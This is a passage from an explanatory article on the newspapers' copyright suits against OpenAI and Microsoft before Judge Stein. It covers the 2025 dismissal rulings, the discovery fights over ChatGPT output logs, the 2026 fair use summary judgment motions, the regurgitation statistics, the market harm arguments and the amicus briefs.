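| Distributing copies without that information | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Unfair competition | Dismissed for good | Dismissed for good |
| Federal trademark dilution | Continues, unchallenged | Continues |
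| New York trademark dilution | Not claimed | Continues |

OpenAI challenged the direct infringement claims only over copying more than three years before each suit. Stein held that the three-year limit runs from when a copyright owner discovers the infringement, or should have discovered it. The Times had reported in November 2020 that OpenAI's system had analysed nearly a trillion words from the internet, but this did not show the Times should have known its own articles were among them. Stein left OpenAI free to raise the point again if pretrial discovery produced better evidence.

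The newspapers also claimed contributory infringement, as a fallback in case the court held users rather than the companies directly responsible for copied output. The companies cited an earlier case in which the only person shown to have made an infringing copy was the copyright owner's own lawyer. Stein found the newspapers' evidence stronger than in that case, because they had supplied well over 100 pages of examples and pointed to widely publicised cases of users obtaining copyrighted text. He also found it plausible that the companies knew or had reason to know of this, partly because the Times had told them.

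The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids intentionally removing copyright management information, such as bylines and copyright notices, when the person removing it knows or has reason to know that this will help or hide infringement. The Times reasoned that OpenAI must have removed this information during training because ChatGPT's output lacked it. Stein disagreed because the outputs were excerpts, and a notice could have stayed in the training data without appearing in an excerpt.

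The Daily News plaintiffs had described how the removal worked. They alleged that OpenAI built WebText with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, which extract the main text of a web page and leave out material such as copyright notices. That was enough for the "copycat" complaint's claim against OpenAI to continue, while the Times's claim failed. The Times had filed an amended complaint in August 2024, four months after the Daily News plaintiffs made this allegation, but Stein found no such detail in it. Neither group had specific evidence that Microsoft removed the information.

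Stein also dismissed the claim that the companies had distributed copies without this information, reasoning that the chatbots had produced only excerpts. That is hard to reconcile with the Daily News complaint, which alleges that Copilot reproduced several articles in full, including the one about the eclipse. Stein may have read the screenshots differently, but he did not explain the discrepancy. He dismissed the claims about copyright management information without prejudice, so the newspapers could refile them with better allegations.

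**Unfair competition.** Federal copyright law overrides most state-law claims about copying. A narrow exception covers "hot news", where a competitor free-rides on time-sensitive reporting by selling it as its own, and threatens the existence of the business that gathered it. Stein found that the newspapers' prompts had mostly named the article or quoted from it, so whoever wrote them already knew the source. The prompts therefore hurt this claim, although they had not defeated the newspapers' contributory infringement claim.

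The Daily News plaintiffs said that Copilot had reproduced part of an Orlando Sentinel story in response to at least one prompt that did not specifically identify the article. Stein did not discuss that example separately. His ruling ended free riding as a separate claim, but the newspapers could still sue over retrieved text under copyright law. They might not be able to sue over every summary, because Stein held in the Center for Investigative Reporting's case that bullet-point summaries of articles did not infringe, since they conveyed the facts in different words and a different arrangement.

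OpenAI argued that the regional newspapers' names were not famous enough for federal protection against trademark dilution. Stein found the newspapers' allegations of fame sufficient, citing more than a century of publication, readers in all 50 states and many Pulitzer Prizes. He also rejected Microsoft's argument that New York's dilution law unconstitutionally regulated business in other states.

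### Lieberman's account of the ruling

Lieberman told Lawdragon that all the copyright claims were "intact" and that "almost all of our other claims survived as well". He was right about the infringement claims. His description of the other claims is fair for the Daily News plaintiffs if one counts by the headings in their complaint, since three of their four other counts survived at least in part. It is wrong for the Times, which kept only one of its three other claims, the dilution claim that nobody had challenged.

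Other summaries are also unreliable on this point. Lawdragon's introduction to the interview lists the claims that survived but omits those Stein dismissed. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's case note, *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025), wrongly reports that all the claims about copyright management information failed.

In a court filing that Allyn quotes, Microsoft's lawyers wrote that copyright law was "no more an obstacle to the LLM than it was to the VCR". They were alluding to the Supreme Court's 1984 ruling for Sony that selling a copying device is not contributory infringement if people widely use it for legitimate purposes. Lieberman replied in the Lawdragon interview that the companies were in effect selling VCRs "pre-loaded with thousands of copyrighted movies for which they never paid". He added that Stein had denied the motions to dismiss "in part for that reason".

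That is largely accurate, although the comparison to pre-loaded films is Lieberman's, not Stein's. Stein reasoned that the Sony decision did not defeat the contributory claim because the Supreme Court had ruled after a trial, on a different theory of liability and on different facts. He noted that Sony had no contact with its customers after the sale, whereas a chatbot company responds to each prompt, and that Sony had not built its recorder out of other people's works. He compared the AI companies to a film producer who made an unauthorised version of *Ben Hur* and so supplied the work itself, not just the means of copying it.

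Stein used the resemblance to a pre-loaded VCR as part of one reason for letting the contributory infringement claim proceed. He did not apply it to the companies' own copying for training, or to fair use. The newspapers later dropped the contributory claim after a new Supreme Court decision, along with their trademark dilution claims, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), so the comparison has lost most of its practical importance in the case.

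## Lead counsel, new suits and the fair use motions, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 a panel of federal judges sent a dozen copyright suits against OpenAI to Stein as multidistrict litigation, which puts related cases under one judge for the stages before trial. The plaintiffs included book authors and newspapers. On May 22 Stein chose lead and co-lead counsel for the plaintiffs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Picks Firms Arguing Against OpenAI in Consolidated Suit* (2025), they included Lieberman and Maisel, Ian Crosby and Davida Brook of Susman Godfrey, and lawyers from two other firms.

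Lead counsel in this kind of litigation agree on common positions, divide up the witnesses and documents, file joint briefs and speak for the group in court. Each client still decides whether to settle its own case. The appointment gave Lieberman a say in the strategy of publishers he does not represent, but because the lawyers work jointly, it is hard to tell who did what. Maisel and Brook signed a key letter about evidence in November 2025, and Crosby signed the publishers' main brief in September 2026. The clearest record of Lieberman's own argument in court is the January 2025 hearing, where he accused the companies of free riding. His later statements come from interviews and the press.

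### The fight over output logs

Much of the discovery concerned output logs, the stored records of users' conversations with ChatGPT, which the newspapers wanted to search for copied articles. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery for Stein, ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers defended the order by pointing out that a large amount of historical evidence was already unavailable, according to MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In*. Stein upheld the order in June after an hours-long tutorial on generative AI, Law360 reported.

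In November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that she had given too little weight to users' privacy, and that such a large disclosure broke the rule that discovery must be proportionate to the needs of a case. Maisel and Brook asked the court to hold OpenAI to its original estimated delivery date of November 14. They noted that the publishers would see the logs only through a secure remote system. OpenAI eventually produced the sample, and both sides' experts searched it.

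On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logged conversations dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to block regurgitation, so they could show what the models did without it. In April, a judge gave the plaintiffs more time to question an OpenAI employee. According to Law360, the judge found that the witness was unprepared and that OpenAI's lawyers had impeded the first session with repeated objections.

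The plaintiffs had asked for sanctions by March, but Wang put off a decision. In July the news organisations asked again. They accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output for their work (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). Both defendants opposed the motion. Microsoft warned of "significant spillover prejudice" to itself (Whitford, 2026, *Microsoft joins OpenAI in opposing US sanctions motion against ChatGPT maker*).

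Because the motion was still pending in September, the publishers did not seek summary judgment against OpenAI over its chatbot's output or its retrieval of articles. They considered those claims unready until the court had dealt with the missing evidence.

### Four further suits

While the first cases were in discovery, Rothwell Figg filed four more. On November 26, 2025, nine other newspapers owned or managed by MediaNews Group sued OpenAI and Microsoft in the same Manhattan court. They include the Boston Herald, the Hartford Courant and The San Diego Union-Tribune. Maio's *9 more newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft* reports that the nine newspapers want more than $10 billion. Lieberman repeated his argument about chips and programmers, and said OpenAI "steals the raw material" for its products.

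No court has assessed the $10 billion demand. At the legal maximum of $150,000 per work, reaching that sum would require about 67,000 wilfully infringed articles.

U.S. News & World Report sued OpenAI alone. The other two suits, by the Chicago Tribune and The New York Times, were against Perplexity, whose search service answers questions from web pages it retrieves. Those two cases mainly concern what Perplexity fetches from the newspapers and shows to users, and depend much less on how a company trained a language model. Lieberman made the same free-riding complaint to Stein in January 2025. The Times also objects to invented text that Perplexity attributes to it.

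The summary judgment motions filed in September 2026 do not cover any of the four suits. The nine newspapers' case is proceeding separately from the 2024 Daily News case, and Perplexity is not a defendant in the litigation before Stein. His ruling could influence how other judges treat retrieval, but it would not decide the Perplexity cases.

Other publishers have since sued with different lawyers. A suit on behalf of nearly 400 newspapers was filed in June 2026, and Klaris Law filed a complaint for The Seattle Times and Newsday that September.

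### Cox v. Sony and contributory infringement

The newspapers lost their contributory infringement claim before the fair use motions. Stein had let it proceed in 2025 partly because the companies plausibly knew what users were doing.

In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment, a case about an internet provider whose subscribers pirated music. The Court rejected the rule that a company is liable if it knows of infringement and materially contributes to it. A plaintiff now has to show intent. OpenAI argued on June 11 that the ruling ended the newspapers' claim (Clough, 2026, *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims*).

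The Times gave up the claim against OpenAI within two weeks and asked to add a new one against Microsoft. The Times alleged that Microsoft had built a computing platform specifically to train OpenAI's models and had supplied copyrighted works for the training, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). This theory concerned OpenAI's copying, so it did not depend on users. The Daily News plaintiffs also asked to add new theories against Microsoft. Stein refused both requests in August because the newspapers had not shown good cause for changing their complaints so late. He dismissed the old contributory claims and the trademark dilution claims for good, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports.

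The newspapers can still argue that the companies themselves copied articles, including when a chatbot reproduces one. But if a court considers the user responsible for that copy, the newspapers no longer have their fallback argument.

### The motions of September 4, 2026

OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers asked for summary judgment on the same day. The publishers were the Times, the Daily News plaintiffs, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. PPC Land reports that together they assert rights in more than 10.8 million works, about six million of them Times articles. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts found that its training used only 6.3 million.

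In their 92-page joint brief, the publishers ask Stein to find the defendants liable for copying at five stages. Four are acquiring the articles, training on them, retrieving them to answer questions and reproducing them in answers. The description of the other is redacted.

Comparing millions of articles by hand is impossible, so the publishers used a text-matching test. For the Times and the Daily News plaintiffs, an article counts only if both of these are true:

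- At least 80% of its three-word sequences also appear in the defendants' copy.
- The two texts share a sequence of 16 words.

The first condition measures how much of the article appears, and the second makes a chance resemblance unlikely. The experts removed quotations before comparing, so that two reports would not match just because they quoted the same speech. Ziff Davis used a different test. The publishers would let a jury decide about articles below the thresholds.

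They also want damages counted per article instead of per newspaper issue. Statutory damages for infringement normally start at $750 per work, so if all six million Times articles qualified, the minimum would be about $4.5 billion.

OpenAI obtained a collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from the Linguistic Data Consortium, whose licence allowed only non-commercial language research, education and technology development. This helps the publishers more than their figures for text taken from the open web do, because the archive was already available under a licence that restricted its use.

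### How often the chatbots copied

OpenAI's main evidence is that ChatGPT almost never reproduces the articles. Its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports several searches and experiments. Microsoft gave its own figures for Copilot, which Abu-Fadel (2026) summarises in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*.

| Test, as the defendants report it | Size | Result |
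|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert searched users' chats | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim copies, 0.00012% |
| OpenAI's expert asked about random articles | 710 articles, over 68,000 answers | No copies |
| OpenAI's expert tried to force copying | 19 articles, over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Publishers' experts tried to force copying | Over 250 million prompts | Partial copies of under 2.6% of works |
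| Microsoft searched users' chats | 8.2 million Copilot conversations | 59,545 shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content |

The publishers' experts found almost the same rate for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, 0.00011% for the Times and Daily News articles. The longest verbatim passages were 29 and 43 words. These results undercut any claim that people commonly use ChatGPT to read old newspaper articles for free.

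The 88 million earlier logs do not seem to have added much evidence of copying. OpenAI's expert reviewed 68 alleged copies from 108 million conversations, which matches the combined size of the two sets of logs. That is a lower rate than in the 20 million sample, although the experts may not have counted the same way. Neither figure covers conversations that OpenAI deleted.

The forced copying is harder to dismiss, because less than 2.6% of some ten million works could still be more than 250,000 articles. The publishers can use that as evidence that the models retain parts of their training data. OpenAI replies that the experts needed unreleased models and special settings, and that they recovered on average under 4.4% of each article from which they extracted text. In the Google Books case, where the federal appeals court in New York found fair use, the plaintiffs' experts had recovered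 16% of a book.

Copilot's rate, about one conversation in 140, is far higher than ChatGPT's. Copilot retrieves web pages, which may explain part of the difference, but a shared run of 16 words can also be a quotation. Microsoft found only 24 responses that passed a stricter test, a count separate from OpenAI's 24.

All these tests measure the models' output. The publishers also sue over the copies the companies made to acquire the articles and train on them. A low rate of regurgitation helps OpenAI against those claims only as part of its fair use defence.

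### Retrieval and copyright notices

OpenAI also asks Stein to rule that Browse, ChatGPT's web search feature, is fair use. It says the feature extracts facts, limits how many words an answer can take from one source, and links to the pages it used. OpenAI also says that for more than 96% of the alleged copies, it had received only a short snippet from Microsoft's Bing search engine. These points answer Lieberman's free-riding argument better than OpenAI's lawyer did in January 2025, when he said that ChatGPT was not a document retrieval system.

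As a second defence, OpenAI argues that publishers gave implied permission until they blocked its crawler. A website can block it with two lines in robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch. Times employees discussed OpenAI's announcement of the crawler in April 2023, but the paper took nearly a year to block it. The date the Daily News plaintiffs blocked it is redacted. In their opposition of October 23, the publishers replied that copyright is not an "opt out" system and that they had objected through their terms of use, their blocking of bots and their lawsuits, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

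The publishers' claim that OpenAI removed copyright notices, which Stein let the Daily News plaintiffs pursue in 2025, now looks weaker. OpenAI says its software extracted readable text from web pages and discarded everything else, so it never set out to remove notices. It relies on *McGucken v. Shutterstock*, a 2026 ruling from an appeals court whose decisions bind Stein. The court ruled for Shutterstock, which had stripped data from every uploaded image, mainly to avoid viruses and the spread of personal information. The publishers answer that OpenAI designed its software to remove the notices.

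### Market harm

The publishers argue that chatbots replace newspapers because both answer readers' questions about the news. In their brief, they cite Microsoft's internal records, which show that users clicked through to the publishers' sites less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing searches, though the size of the difference is redacted. They also cite Cloudflare's chief executive, who said that by June 2025 OpenAI was collecting 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, compared with 18 for Google.

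OpenAI hired the economist Avi Goldfarb, who compared individual users' visits to the newspapers' sites and found no effect from adopting ChatGPT. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised this study but produced no measurement of their own. It also says the Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025. That growth is weak evidence that ChatGPT did no harm, since the paper might have grown faster without it. It is also little evidence about the regional papers for which Lieberman is lead counsel, whose traffic and subscription figures are redacted. Goldfarb's study tests ChatGPT's effect more directly. The publishers' best reply is that fair use is a defence, so the defendants must prove the absence of harm.

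Newspapers may lose visits if readers ask ChatGPT for yesterday's facts, but copyright does not protect facts. OpenAI argues that copyright protects publishers only against competition that uses their own wording.

The publishers try to get around this with a theory called market dilution, which holds that a model trained on articles can flood the market with competing text and lower the value of the originals, even if it copies no sentence. Judge Vince Chhabria had suggested the theory in a case that authors brought against Meta, though he ruled for Meta. The publishers calculate that generating a million 500-word articles with OpenAI's models would cost about $6,800. That low cost does not show that readers have left the Chicago Tribune for synthetic news.

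### Unsealed messages

On September 17 the court unsealed internal documents that supported the publishers on this point. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*). Brent Hecht, the applied science director at Microsoft, said the scraping of news was potentially the "largest theft of labor in human history" and made "a complete mockery" of fair use (Moren, 2026, *Unsealed documents show Microsoft, OpenAI executives all too aware of ethical concerns*).

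Turley's remarks are more useful to the publishers than Hecht's, though Hecht's got more attention. Turley ran the product and was describing its effect on the market, which is one of the fair use factors. Hecht was giving an opinion on a legal question that Stein has to decide himself. But Turley may have meant that ChatGPT replaces visits to news sites by supplying facts, and OpenAI says copyright does not protect against that.

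### The Justice Department and the amicus briefs

The federal government backed OpenAI in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which is stamped September 1, although some reports date it to September 3. The department argues that training is highly transformative because the model learns statistical patterns from articles written to inform or entertain people. It adds that compulsory licence fees would favour the largest technology companies, which could afford them, and "old mainstream media companies", which would collect them.

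The government is not a party, and its view does not bind Stein. Its lawyers addressed only training and took no position on whether retrieval is fair use. Matthew Sag, a law professor, welcomed their rejection of the market dilution theory and stressed that Chhabria had discussed it without full argument from the parties.

The publishers' October opposition was directed at OpenAI and Microsoft, but it disputes the same view of training. The publishers say that the companies used the articles for their original purpose, delivering news to readers. They also say the defendants' experts admitted that the models did not need news articles to develop general abilities. This seems to conflict with the Daily News complaint, which quoted OpenAI as saying it could not train leading models without copyrighted material. Both statements can be true, since news is only one kind of copyrighted text, but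 it now helps the publishers' case if the models did not need news.

On November 6 Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). News organisations, record companies and Hollywood unions supported the plaintiffs. Library associations, technology trade groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported the defendants.

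Both sides have advertised their support. The Copyright Alliance, which filed a brief for the plaintiffs, announced that most of the 52 briefs it had counted by then favoured copyright owners. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that OpenAI published excerpts from 20 submissions for fair use and mentioned none against it. One of the 20 was Sag's, which Hendrix lists as supporting neither party.

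The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also supported neither party. It told the court that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If the court agreed, it would reject much of the newspapers' case but accept the argument Lieberman has pressed most in court.

Both defendants have asked for oral argument. No argument date, ruling or settlement had been reported by early December 2026. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) had predicted that Stein would decide within months whether some or all of the case should go to trial in 2027.

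### Lieberman's forecast of a paid market

Lieberman predicted in 2025 that AI companies would eventually pay for content, as Spotify pays for music. Some already do. OpenAI has a licensing and technology agreement with Axios, and Amazon licenses work from the Times, which is suing three other companies. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion in the largest publicly reported copyright settlement in the AI industry.

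The settlement supports the forecast less than its size suggests. The judge in that case had found that training on books was fair use, and Anthropic paid for taking copies from pirate libraries, not for training on them.

The licensing deals are also ambiguous. The Justice Department notes that publishers can sell real-time, paywalled or proprietary material whether or not training is fair use, because a developer may pay for access it could not otherwise get. OpenAI might therefore pay for current Denver Post articles while maintaining that it owes nothing for the paper's archive. Spotify, by contrast, needed permission to stream both old and new songs.

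Lieberman's forecast will probably hold for fresh reporting, which chatbots need to answer questions about current events. Payment for past training is much less certain. The Times published more than 95% of the articles it is suing over before OpenAI was founded in 2015. If Stein rules that training on them was fair use, AI companies will have little reason to pay for them.
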